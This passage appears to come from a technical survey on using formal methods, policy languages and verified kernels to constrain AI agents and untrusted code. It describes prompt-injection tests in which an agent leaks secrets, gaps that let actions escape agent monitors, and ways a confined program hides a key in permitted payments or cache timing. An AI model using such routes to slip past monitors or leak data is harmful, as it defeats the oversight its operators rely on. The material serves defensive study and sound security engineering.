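Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that such reviews fail at the scale at which agents work. Watson's remedy builds on work at AWS, where engineers had used solvers to analyse access policies for cloud servers and storage. The operator sets a boundary in advance, and the solver searches for an action that the draft rule would allow but the boundary would not. For example, an agent that needs to post a comment on a code repository might propose a rule that lets it write to any address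 under that repository. If the boundary excludes changes to the list of administrators, the solver can return that change as a counterexample, so the developer no longer has to spot it in the text of the rule.

The result applies only to what the solver's model includes. If the model ignores part of a web request, the solver treats two requests that differ only in that part as identical, even if one reads a file and the other deletes it. NVIDIA accordingly describes its policy prover as checking whether "modeled permissions" stay within the operator's boundaries.

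OpenShell originally used YAML, a general configuration format, for its policies. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains why NVIDIA is switching to Cedar. A solver can always determine how two Cedar policies compare, Cedar is an open standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies, whose decisions depend on earlier events.

### FORGE: rules about an agent's history

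The four payment rules apply to each request separately. Many rules for agents, such as "do not publish code until a security scan has covered the latest edits", depend on earlier events. Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor called FORGE for such rules, including the rule about untrusted input and sensitive data.

FORGE stores its record of influences as a graph that links events such as messages, tool calls and tool results. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language from database research in which a definition can refer to itself. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the definition covers influence through any number of steps. If an agent summarizes an untrusted vendor document, puts the summary in a plan and drafts an email from the plan, the email is tainted. Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts. In tests with 32 agents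 running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues argue that FORGE enforces its rules by construction, since an action that a rule denies never runs. This holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the graph is accurate. A missing link in the graph can hide influence that a rule was meant to catch, while an extra link only causes unnecessary refusals. FORGE intercepts the tool calls and web requests of the agent frameworks it supports, but not data that an agent's code writes directly to a network socket. The interception code, the graph and the rule engine are all trusted, and no machine-checked proof covers them.

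In one test of FORGE, an agent told not to leak secrets read a document containing an attacker's orders. It sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials without FORGE and in none with it. A larger test used AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. An agent with only a prompt-based defence fell for 14.1 per cent of the attacks. FORGE reduced this to 0.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. A stricter rule, which blocks any consequential action once untrusted text may have influenced the agent, reduced successful attacks to 0.6 per cent and completed tasks to 33.2 per cent. Some of the remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

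### ContractWarden: limits in the Linux kernel

An approved tool call can start a command shell, and the shell can start other programs that make no tool calls. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore enforces its limits in the Linux kernel, which handles the file and network requests of all these programs.

The limits form a short contract. For each file or folder on a list, a person chooses one of three settings. *Allow* adds no restriction, *deny* blocks access, and *no_egress* lets the agent use the file but then cuts the agent off from the network. A language model may suggest the settings, but a person confirms each one. The agent's program cannot start until the contract is in force.

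The *no_egress* setting works like the two-state monitor that blocks sending after a secret is read, except that the mark spreads. Suppose the payroll file has this setting:

1. Program A opens a network connection and then reads the payroll file. The kernel marks A.
2. A tries to send data over the open connection. The kernel refuses, because it checks each send as well as each new connection.
3. A writes to a temporary file, and the kernel marks the file.
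4. Program B reads the temporary file, and the kernel marks B. B can no longer send anything over the network either.

The mark spreads even if A wrote only the word "hello" to the temporary file, and an ordinary task cannot remove it. This causes false alarms, but it also stops an agent from clearing the mark by passing data through another program.

Cui and colleagues tested 19 security properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. Repeating the tests helps catch faults that depend on timing, but the runs cover only 19 scenarios, all chosen by the designers. The design has no formal proof. It relies on the Linux kernel, the privileged program that installs the contract, and the person's choices. It does not protect unlisted files, and a rule for a folder does not apply to a file 32 levels below it. Tests that did little except open and read files took about 12 to 13 per cent longer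 in a virtual machine and 36 to 62 per cent longer on a physical machine.

### Rules that depend on a guess

A rule such as "do not send confidential text to an outside service" needs something to decide what is confidential, often a classifier that outputs a probability. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show how a monitor can make errors by turning each probability into a yes or no too early.

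In the paper's example, an agent is about to send an outside service text based on two messages. The classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first is confidential and 0.25 that the second is. A monitor that treats anything below 0.5 as harmless allows the text to be sent. But sending it breaks the rule if *either* message is confidential. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If they are never both confidential, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Since the relationship between them is unknown, a cautious monitor uses the worst case, 0.70, and blocks the text.

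With many facts and a long history, the exact worst case takes far too long to compute. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation and prove that it is never below the true worst case. It may be above it, in which case the monitor blocks some harmless actions. On benchmarks for agents that use terminals and tools, their method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods.

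The proof takes the error rates of the classifiers and other tools as given, but engineers can estimate them by testing. For example, if a tool for blacking out names makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its error rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That estimate applies only to documents like the ones in the trials. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot influence how often a tool fails, but someone who can write the agent's input may well try. If an attacker succeeds, the computed bound on the risk no longer holds.

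### Which parts have proofs

The evidence for these systems differs a good deal:

| System | Proved | Tested | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Properties of the Lean model, and the translation for the solver | Agreement between the Rust engine and the model | The rules, the facts supplied, and the application that asks |
| FORGE | Nothing by machine; the guarantee rests on an argument from the design | Resistance to attacks, completed tasks and speed | Interception, the event graph, the rule engine and the rules |
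| ContractWarden | Nothing | 19 properties, 30 times each | The Linux kernel, the installing program and the person's choices |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method | The computed risk is never too low for the given error rates | The balance of security and usefulness | The error rates, the rules and the interception |

"Verified" can mean different things in different systems. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the word for a kernel that records and limits agents' actions. The paper offers proof sketches for five properties and tests of the program, but it assumes that the kernel's code is correct and leaves machine-checked proofs to future work. *Tether* (2026) has a machine-checked proof for its rule engine, which takes earlier actions into account. A separate sandbox works out what an agent did from its processes, files and network calls, and the designers tested that part with random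 inputs. Proving the engine and testing the sandbox is sensible because the engine is small and exactly defined, while the sandbox has to interpret the behaviour of a whole operating system.

### Do the rules grow back into a specification?

The main objection to a policy layer is that it may not stay small. The owner wants the bookkeeping agent to pay what the company owes and nothing else, but the four Cedar rules fall well short of ensuring that. For example, an approved supplier could send an invoice for goods that never arrived, and rule 2 would let the agent pay it.

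The owner could add a rule that each invoice must match an order. That rule would soon need exceptions for partial deliveries, agreed discounts, deposits due before delivery, and freight charges missing from the order. The owner would also need a rule to catch an invoice that arrives twice under different numbers. Together, these reasonable rules describe how to run an accounts department, and the company gave that job to an agent because nobody wanted to write such a description.

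Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy layer on airline and retail customer-service tasks. Each set of tasks came with hundreds of lines of instructions about bookings, refunds and payments, which the researchers translated into Datalog. Some of the rules depend on what the customer said, such as whether the customer asked for checked bags. To apply such a rule, the monitor has to interpret a conversation, which is the part of the agent's work that nobody can specify. With the rules in force, the average success rate across three models rose from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail tasks and from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks, where nearly a fifth of attempts still failed.

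Defenders of policy layers can reply that the rules don't need to capture intent. ContractWarden's contract has one word for each file or folder, however complicated the agent's task is. The four Cedar rules stay the same when the company changes its discounts or freight terms, whereas the detailed rules would need rewriting each time.

The reply holds up for the Cedar example, but the rules are short partly because they leave the hard decisions to people. Someone has to decide which suppliers to mark as *approved*, and a manager has to judge the larger payments. A manager who signs a hundred of them a day may stop reading them. The rules also permit some losses. The agent could make twenty payments of 1,000 euros to the wrong approved supplier, and the policy would allow each one.

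A daily limit would cap that loss. The company could add one condition to rule 2:

```
context.unsignedToday + context.euros <= 5000
```

Whatever the agent does, it can then spend at most 5,000 euros a day without a signature, and the owner can understand this guarantee without knowing anything about invoices. The code that keeps the running total becomes part of the trusted computing base, and it must count correctly when two requests arrive at once. Negative amounts also become dangerous, because adding a payment of −1,000 euros lowers the total and allows another 1,000 euros in real payments. Rules 2 and 3 must therefore both require an amount above zero.

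## Working out what the unspecified code can still do

The daily limit in the Cedar example caps what the bookkeeping agent can spend without a signature. The owner also needs to know what the agent could reveal, whom it could mislead, and whether the bills will get paid. A residual guarantee is a written statement of what stays within limits whatever the unspecified code does, and what has no limit.

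### From a list of rights to a guarantee

A builder can work out the residual guarantee in four steps:

1. List every right the remainder has. Include the people who see its output.
2. Assume that it uses each right in the worst possible way.
3. Follow the effects through each channel to other programs and people, and consider rights in combination.
4. Write down which effects have a limit and which do not.

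The third step is necessary because a program can indirectly cause effects that it has no right to cause directly. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to objects it can access directly, from authority, which also includes what it can bring about through other programs. If Bob may not read a password file but Alice may, and Alice sends Bob copies, then Bob has the authority to read it. An analysis that assumes every program is hostile is safe but pessimistic, because it reliably rules out some effects but leaves others as possible. A builder who has proved how the trusted programs behave can use those facts to rule out some of the others.

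Functions that each obey a security rule can together defeat its purpose. *Necessity Specifications for Robustness* (Mackay, Drossopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank module with a transfer function that checks the account's password and a second function that lets anyone set a new password. An attacker can set the password to 42 and then use it to transfer the money. The rule "the balance falls only when somebody calls transfer with the correct password" still holds. Mackay and colleagues replace it with the rule that the balance can never fall in the future unless somebody outside the module has the current password now. The faulty module breaks this rule, but a module that requires the old password to set a new one satisfies it.

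### An invoice application of 300,000 lines

Suppose a company has an invoice application with 300,000 lines of code and no specification. The application reads incoming invoices, calculates what the company owes and sends payment requests to a small verified component that holds the bank credentials. The component pays only the 64 suppliers on an approved list, with limits of 2,000 euros per payment and 20 payments a day. The application's only other connection to the outside world is the accountants' screens.

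| Right | Worst use | What has a limit | What has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Misread or ignore them | The application cannot alter the originals | Mistakes in what it reads |
| Read the supplier list | Pick suppliers to overpay | It cannot change the list | Which listed suppliers it picks |
| Request payments | Send the maximum to suppliers who are owed nothing | 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 euros a day | Whether a payment is right, or happens at all |
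| Show reports to accountants | Hide wrong payments and recommend a fake supplier | It cannot approve a supplier itself | What the accountants believe and do |

If the counter for the 40,000-euro daily limit resets at midnight, the application can make 20 payments just before and 20 just after, sending out 80,000 euros within minutes. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day prevents this. Even then, the company can lose 1.2 million euros if nobody notices the improper payments for 30 days. The accountants should therefore check payments against a statement obtained directly from the bank, because the application could falsify its own reports.

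The limit covers only money that leaves through payments. If the application pays nobody, the company may face late fees or lose a supplier, and the payment component does not limit those losses.

The last row of the table shows how authority can exceed permission. The application cannot write to the supplier list, but an accountant can. If a false report persuades the accountant to add an attacker's account as supplier 65, up to 40,000 euros a day can go to the attacker.

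The guarantee is that, whatever the application does, at most 40,000 euros leaves the account in any 24 hours, and only to suppliers on the list. Nothing ensures that a payment matches a debt, that the company pays its debts, or that the reports are true.

### Hiding a key in the payments

The application can also use permitted payments to send out information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to keep that data from the program's owner. Even if the program cannot write files or send messages, it can encode information in its bill, which the owner has to see.

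In the invoice example, a payment can have any of 200,000 amounts, from 0.01 to 2,000.00 euros, and go to any of 64 suppliers, which gives 200,000 × 64 = 12,800,000 possible payments. Choosing one of them conveys log₂ 12,800,000, or about 23.6 bits. Twenty payments a day convey about 472 bits to someone who sees them all in order, such as an intruder at the bank. Eleven payments are enough to convey a 256-bit encryption key.

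A single supplier sees less, but if it receives all 20 payments, the amounts alone carry about 352 bits, which is enough to leak the key. The spending limit does almost nothing to protect the key. Even if each payment is at most 10 euros, the application can send the key to a dishonest supplier in 26 payments over two days, for at most 260 euros in total.

Lampson's remedy, called masking, is to let the caller determine everything the confined program would put into the channel. Lampson compares a bill set by the customer to a purchase order, which the vendor is free to refuse. Similarly, suppliers could send signed electronic invoices directly to the payment component, and the application would only choose which ones to pay. If 20 invoices are due each day and the component pays the chosen ones in a fixed order at a fixed hour, the application makes 20 yes-or-no choices a day. It can then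 leak at most 20 bits a day, so leaking the key would take at least 13 days.

This makes the payment component larger, because it now has to read invoices and check signatures. If the application doesn't need the key, keeping the key out of its compartment is better still. The calculation also leaves out timing leaks, which need separate treatment.

### Robust property preservation

The limit of 40,000 euros has to hold beside any application code, and it has to survive the translation of the payment component into machine code. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction*, give a formal account of such guarantees. They call the protected program P and the unknown code linked with it the context C, and write C[P] for the two together. P *robustly satisfies* a property if:

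For every context C, every run of C[P] has the property.

This is the "for every program U" guarantee, with P as the enforcement kernel and C as the remainder. Abate and colleagues add an analysis of compilation. Suppose engineers write the payment component in a language with private variables and prove that no other code in that language can change its counter of payments. After compilation, the component may share a process with a hostile machine-code library. If the library overwrites the counter with zero, the component makes a twenty-first payment. The running system has then lost the property, even though the proof about the source code is still correct.

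A compiler can be correct in the ordinary sense and still allow this. Ordinary correctness requires a complete compiled program to behave as its source code allows, and does not consider hostile code added afterwards. *Robust property preservation* requires that if P robustly satisfies a property in the source language, then its compiled form, P↓, does so beside any machine code. For properties of single runs, an equivalent condition is easier to prove:

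For every program P, machine-code context C and run t, if the compiled program P↓ linked with C can produce t, then P linked with some source-language context C′ can also produce t.

The condition requires every attack on the compiled program to correspond to an attack that was already possible in the source language, and the proof about the source code covers all of those. A run with a twenty-first payment has no counterpart in the source language, so the compiler in the example fails the condition. The builder can choose the remedy, such as putting the library in a separate address space or a sandbox, or using hardware capabilities.

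Preserving properties of single runs does not protect secrets. A compiler might let machine code read P's private variables. In one run, a hostile context reads the secret number 7 and prints it. A source-language context can produce the same run by guessing 7, so the condition holds even though the secret has leaked. Abate and colleagues exclude this with a stronger condition, which requires a single C′ to match every run of C. One context cannot guess right for two different secrets. The weaker condition is easier to achieve and is enough for a builder who only needs the spending limit, but not for one who needs to keep a key secret.

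A property also has to specify which components' actions it covers. The promise "no payment above 2,000 euros leaves the company" holds only if the application can't reach the bank except through the payment component. If it might have another route, the builder can promise only that the payment component never makes such a payment, even when the application sends it deceptive requests.

Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for F*, the language that EverParse uses. *SecRef* (2025) proves that a verified program that shares mutable memory with unverified code still delivers its promised result, whatever the unverified code is, provided the verified program starts first. *Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the strongest criterion that Abate and colleagues defined, which also covers comparisons between different programs.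 That proof applies to a small part of F* without general recursion, and it ends at a simple functional language that another compiler must turn into machine code.

Andrici and colleagues give the example of a verified wrapper around an AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent work on it, reads it again, and reports success only if a checking function accepts the new contents. This guarantee holds for any agent, but the agent may never succeed. The guarantee also covers only that file, so the agent could have written nonsense to another.

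### Five kinds of remaining harm

The harm that an enforcement kernel leaves possible falls into five kinds, and the available remedies give very different evidence.

| Kind of harm | Invoice example | What could reduce it | What evidence that gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | Pays 910 euros instead of 190 | Testing, redundancy | An estimated error rate |
| Refusal to work | Pays nobody | A backup, or an alarm that alerts a person | Proof if the backup is verified, otherwise tests |
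| Harm within granted rights | Pays suppliers who are owed nothing | Narrower rights | Proof for every program, but only of the narrower rule |
| Leaks through allowed channels | Hides a key in the amounts | Fewer choices for the application | A calculated limit, if the list of channels is complete |
| Misled users | Recommends a fake supplier | A trusted display, human approval | A measured rate at which people notice |

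*Wrong results.* If the application handles 3,000 test invoices without a mistake, its error rate on similar invoices is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, though a malicious program could behave well until the test ends. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that life-critical software would need an impractical amount of testing. Showing with the same confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. An accounts department can accept a much weaker result because the payment component limits the cost of each mistake.

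Redundancy means running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. It works best if the versions fail independently, but Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that versions written by different programmers did not. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated their experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents and a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one version to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the possible groups had no failures.

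The gain was smaller in a broader study of twelve language models and 224 programming problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30 per cent.

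Both experiments gave the programmers a written specification, and Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were difficult or ambiguous. An invoice application has no specification, so the programmers of three versions might all make the same wrong guess about a discount, or the versions might produce different results for an invoice because nobody decided how to treat it.

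The application can still refuse to work. The payment component cannot make it pay a bill, but can alert an accountant when one is about to fall due. To do this, the component needs due dates that do not pass through the application. It could get them from signed invoices sent directly to it, as in the masking scheme.

*Harm within granted rights.* Checking each request separately may not be enough. Amorim and colleagues describe a case in which widely used flight software lets the limit on a drone's pitch rate be set as high as 1,800 degrees a second. When two other settings were high, a rate of 221, one degree above the default limit, crashed the drone. An attacker could therefore bring the drone down with a series of commands that each pass the range check. A monitor can restrict the combination, but only after someone discovers that it is dangerous, and each such discovery adds to the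 policy.

Sometimes a program can do the same job with fewer rights if it has a different interface. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. *cp* receives two file names, so it needs the right to open any file its user might name. *cat* can make the copy using two files that the user's shell has already opened, and it would need no other rights.

Leaks are harder to notice than wrong output because they generally leave no evidence. A supplier who receives the wrong amount will probably complain, and Lampson notes that incorrect output at least leaves the customer with evidence. Testing and complaints are therefore poor protection for a secret, and the builder has to rely on the calculated limit.

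*Misled users.* In February 2025, attackers altered the web interface that the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used to approve transfers. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, employees signed what looked like a routine transfer to the intended destination, and the money went to North Korean operatives. The signers had a separate hardware device but did not verify the full details on it, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. In the invoice system, the payment component could show the supplier and the amount from its own records on a screen that the application cannot draw on, but this would help only if people read it.

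People also stop reading when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

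Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects. Even so, an owner should not count on a signature to stop a bad payment if the same person signs dozens a day. The classifier did much better but still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and an attacker can keep looking for commands it misses.

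### Is the specification problem solved or only postponed?

Supporters of enforcement kernels can argue that the approach avoids the need for a large specification:

1. The losses that matter most come from a few events that somebody can describe briefly.
2. A small kernel can prevent those events whatever the remainder does.
3. The owner can tolerate the remaining harm or reduce it by weaker means.
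4. Therefore nobody needs to specify the remainder.

The first premise is true of the invoice application, since "the account pays out more than 40,000 euros in a day" is a short description. The second is true if the kernel controls every route to the bank. The conclusion also requires the third premise, which people often leave out. For the invoices, whether it is true depends on how many wrong payments the company can absorb and how quickly its accountants find them.

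A critic can argue that the approach merely leaves the hard part undone:

1. The hard part is establishing that the application does its job.
2. The proof about the kernel does not show that it does.
3. Therefore the hard part remains as it was.

The second premise is correct, because the guarantee holds whether or not the application does its job. Whether the first is correct depends on the system. Keeping attackers from taking control of the HACMS helicopter was itself a hard part, and the original version, designed for safety rather than security, had failed at it.

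The kernel, here the payment component, reduces how much evidence the owner needs about the application. Testing only has to show that ordinary mistakes are infrequent, whereas without the kernel it would have to rule out any rare or malicious request that could empty the account. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* similarly describes verification as a lens that focuses review and testing on the critical code that has no proof.

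To see which argument applies to a system, its owner can imagine replacing the unspecified code with a program that makes random permitted requests, and ask how much of what matters would still be safe.

Random data from the camera software would ruin the helicopter's surveillance mission, but the helicopter would stay in its permitted area and its operators would keep control. The first argument is largely right here because the helicopter's owner feared a hijacking more than a failed mission. It would be weaker for a drone carrying urgent medicine.

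A compartment can restrict a compiler to reading source files and writing one output file. But that output is a program that will run elsewhere with its own rights, and the compartment can't stop the compiler from inserting a back door into it. The remedy is to check the output against the source, as the seL4 team did with GCC. This requires formal models of the programming language and the processor. These specifications are large, but people can write them because the programming language and the machine language both have definitions.

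A small verified component in an infusion pump can enforce a maximum dose. If the maximum is 10 milligrams an hour, a permitted dose can still be fatal, because a patient with failing kidneys may tolerate only 2. Too little of the drug may also kill, so the pump cannot stop whenever a dose might be unsafe. Adjusting the limit for kidney function, weight and other medicines would gradually turn it into a specification of the program that chooses the dose. Verifying the component is therefore enough to prevent gross overdoses, but the choice of dose needs its own specification and clinical evidence.

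A kernel can keep the taxpayer's data private and prevent a tax calculator from filing a return without a signature. But the calculator could put a random number in the box for tax owed without violating either rule, and people run the program to get that number. The critic is therefore right again that someone has to turn the tax law into a precise specification and revise it whenever the law changes. A second program written from the same law could catch arithmetic errors, but both programmers might misread the same ambiguous clause.

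## Checking the assumptions behind the proof

The 40,000-euro limit on the invoice application holds only if the kernel and processor under the payment component behave as the proofs take for granted. Every such proof has the form:

If A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then P.

P is the property, and each A is a verification assumption, which somebody has to establish by other means. If an assumption is false, the theorem is still true, but the owner can't use it to conclude P. A proof therefore moves risk from the code it covers to its assumptions.

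An auditor can use a simple bound to decide where to look first. The chance that at least one assumption is false is at most the sum of their separate chances. Suppose one assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false and nine others have 0.1 per cent each. The total risk is then at most 5.9 per cent, and perfect work on the nine would lower that bound by only 0.9 percentage points. These numbers are guesses, but using them keeps an auditor from spending a month on the compiler before anyone has checked the build settings.

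### What seL4's proofs take for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main conditions:

- *Assembly code.* The kernel has about 340 lines of it on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware directly.
- *Boot code.* About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into its first consistent state. The proofs start after that point, although the team once proved an earlier version of this code against a precise model.
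- *Cache management.* A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The proofs assume that the kernel handles it correctly, along with the TLB, a similar store for address translations.
- *Hardware.* The processor must work as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- *Devices.* No device that writes directly to memory may misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel.
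- *Timing.* The confidentiality proof covers what the kernel stores, but not how long things take.

The proof covers virtual memory only in part. The kernel's own memory accesses go through address translations that the kernel controls. The team proved the conditions it thought would make this harmless, but no machine-checked proof shows that these conditions are enough.

The proofs also assume that the kernel saves and restores every register when it switches between programs. They cover only a single processor core and certain combinations of build settings.

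The seL4 Foundation regards a complete list of assumptions as an advantage because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. It says people have thoroughly reviewed the low-level code by hand. Two releases in 2026 tested that review.

### Three flaws fixed in July 2026

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes three security flaws. The first let a program crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm, including in verified configurations:

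1. The program maps a page of memory, so that it can reach the page at some address.
2. It removes the page table that made the address work. The capability for the page still records the old address.
3. It asks the kernel to perform cache maintenance on the page. The kernel uses the old address without checking that the page is still mapped.
4. The processor finds nothing at that address and raises a fault inside the kernel.

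The proof did not catch this flaw because it assumes that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behaviour. That is true if the kernel uses them correctly, but here it did not. The flaw was present in every earlier version, so years of manual review had also missed it.

The Foundation rates the crash as critical, but not every system was exposed, because an attacker needs capabilities for all of those steps. Systems built with CAmkES, the framework HACMS used, do not give their components these capabilities. However, a component with a capability for unused memory could create a thread that has them.

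The second flaw involved PAR_EL1, a register where an Arm processor stores the result of an address translation requested by an operating system. In hypervisor mode, the kernel did not always keep each guest's value separate. One guest could request a translation, be switched off the processor, and then read back a value that another guest had written. The attacker had to write the value at exactly the right moment, and ordinary programs inside a guest were unaffected, so the Foundation rates the flaw as medium.

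This flaw also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that context switching works. It had been present on 64-bit Arm since version 9.0.0, in 2018. The integrity proof for that processor type, which Proofcraft completed in April 2025, limits what one component can change in another. Yet for more than a year after the proof was completed, the flaw still let one component change this register in another.

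The third flaw allowed an attacker to run any code with the kernel's rights. It affected Intel-type processors when the kernel ran 64-bit guests, a configuration with no proof. If the processor failed to enter a virtual machine, the kernel could jump to an address the attacker had chosen. A guest could cause this only with help from its virtual machine monitor. In a retrofit like the helicopter's, the monitor is untrusted and the kernel is supposed to confine it. On the affected versions, 13.0.0 to 15.0.0, an attacker who broke out of Linux into the monitor could have taken control of the whole machine.

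### The audit behind version 17.0.0

The next release, 17.0.0, came out later in 2026. The seL4 Foundation says it resulted from fixing unverified configurations and auditing the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. It contains security fixes, and the Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

Both releases are some evidence that seL4's list of assumptions identifies the right places to look for flaws. Each of the three flaws in July was either in an unverified configuration or in something the proofs explicitly assume. Proofcraft's work on verifying the mixed-criticality configuration also helped uncover several of the other issues fixed in 16.0.0.

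The releases do not measure how reliable the proved code is, because the auditors looked mainly outside the proofs and would have found most of their bugs there anyway. A fair comparison would need equal effort on proved and unproved code. The 32-bit Arm flaw also shows that "verified" does not mean "cannot crash".

Similar mistakes recur. In 2024, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* had already fixed a crash in cache maintenance on 64-bit Arm. An auditor who learns of one such flaw should check all other processor types for similar ones.

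### When the hardware differs from the model

In 2026, Linux distributors published fixes for a flaw in Arm processors that breaks the hardware assumption. To take a page away from a program, a kernel tells the processor to discard the page's address translation and waits until it has done so. Ubuntu's *USN-8727-1* (2026) explains that some processors could report this as finished before earlier writes through the old translation had taken effect everywhere. A program might then write to memory after losing permission. OSV's *OESA-2026-2869* (2026) names about twenty affected processor designs.

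Both notices are about Linux, and neither shows that seL4 is vulnerable. But one of the listed designs is the Cortex-A76, which seL4 began supporting in version 16.0.0. A builder who uses that design should read the manufacturer's list of known faults, because no proof about C code can rule out a fault in the chip.

The IOMMU, the usual protection against devices that write to memory, helps only when it is enabled. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Microkit Release 2.3.0*, systems built with this toolkit for Intel-type processors now use the IOMMU by default, but previously it was disabled.

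The assumption of a single core matters too. On Intel-type machines with several cores, one core could stop another just as a thread was entering the kernel. Before version 16.0.0, this could corrupt the kernel's record of where the thread should resume. This cannot happen on a single core, so the existing proofs do not have to consider it.

### Two programs sharing a cache

A program can learn a secret without reading any memory that holds it. Reading data from a cache might take 4 processor cycles, while fetching it from main memory might take 200. Suppose program A encrypts messages, program B is a spy, and they take turns on a processor whose cache has eight slots:

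1. B reads eight items of its own, one for each slot, so the cache is full of B's data.
2. The kernel switches to A, which looks up one entry in a public table. The position of the entry is a secret digit from 0 to 7. If the digit is 5, the entry goes into slot 5 and pushes out B's item.
3. The kernel switches back to B, which reads its eight items again and times each read.
4. Seven reads take about 4 cycles. Item 5 takes about 200, because it has to come from main memory, so B knows that the digit is 5.

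This is a timing channel. B used only its own memory and a clock, so it broke no rule in seL4's confidentiality theorem, whose model leaves out timing. The method also works on real caches, which have thousands of slots and a lot of noise. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2006) used it in *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* to recover the key of an encrypted Linux disk from 65 milliseconds of measurements.

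A's developers can protect its secrets by making sure that they never affect which address A reads. This doesn't help if A is written to leak them. It can choose one of the eight slots on each turn and so send 3 bits. Sending a 256-bit key then takes 86 turns, which is less than a second at 100 turns a second. The masking scheme for invoices stretched the same leak over at least 13 days, but it gives little protection if the application shares a cache with an accomplice.

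### Partition, flush and pad

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-part defence for the operating system to apply. The researchers built a prototype of it in seL4.

Large caches can be partitioned because they have room to give each program its own share. In a cache with 2,048 groups of slots, each serving 64 bytes of memory at a time, a page of 4,096 bytes uses 64 neighbouring groups. Page 0 therefore uses the same groups as pages 32 and 64, while page 1 uses the next 64 groups. If A gets only even-numbered pages and B only odd-numbered ones, neither can push out the other's data. Both programs also call the kernel, and sharing its code would still connect them, so the prototype gives each side a separate copy of the kernel.

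A single page often spans every group in the smallest caches, so the kernel can't divide them between the two sides. The processor's record of past branches, which it uses to guess the next one, may not be divisible either. The kernel therefore flushes, or resets, both whenever it switches from one side to the other.

A flush takes longer if A has changed a lot of data, because those changes must be written back to main memory. If flushing takes between 5 and 40 microseconds and B starts as soon as it ends, B can read a clock and learn something about A. The kernel therefore pads the switch by starting B at a fixed time, say 50 microseconds after A's turn ends. The interval must be at least as long as the slowest possible flush, or B's start time can still reveal something about A.

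For this to work, the hardware must let the kernel divide or reset every part whose state affects timing, and the kernel must know how long a reset can take. Ge and colleagues found that common Intel and Arm processors did not fully support this, and some leakage remained after they had used every available reset. Researchers at ETH Zurich and their collaborators later added a reset instruction to an open RISC-V processor, and it closed the channels they measured inside the core. Programs running at the same time on different cores are a further problem because they compete for the path to main memory.

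A proof about timing might seem to require the exact duration of every instruction, which manufacturers do not publish. Heiser, Klein and Murray argued in 2019 that it does not. The proof can use an unknown function f:

time of B's next step = f(B's own state, B's share of the cache, the reset parts)

If A cannot affect any of the three inputs, it cannot affect the time, whatever f is. The task is then to show that A leaves certain state unchanged, as in seL4's existing proofs. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) puts time protection into a formal model meant to connect with those proofs. But the confidentiality proof that Proofcraft finished for 64-bit Arm in August 2026 still excludes timing channels.

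### Speculative execution in a WebAssembly process

Processors use speculative execution to save time, guessing which way a branch will go and continuing before they know. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, which Spectre attacks exploit to leak information.

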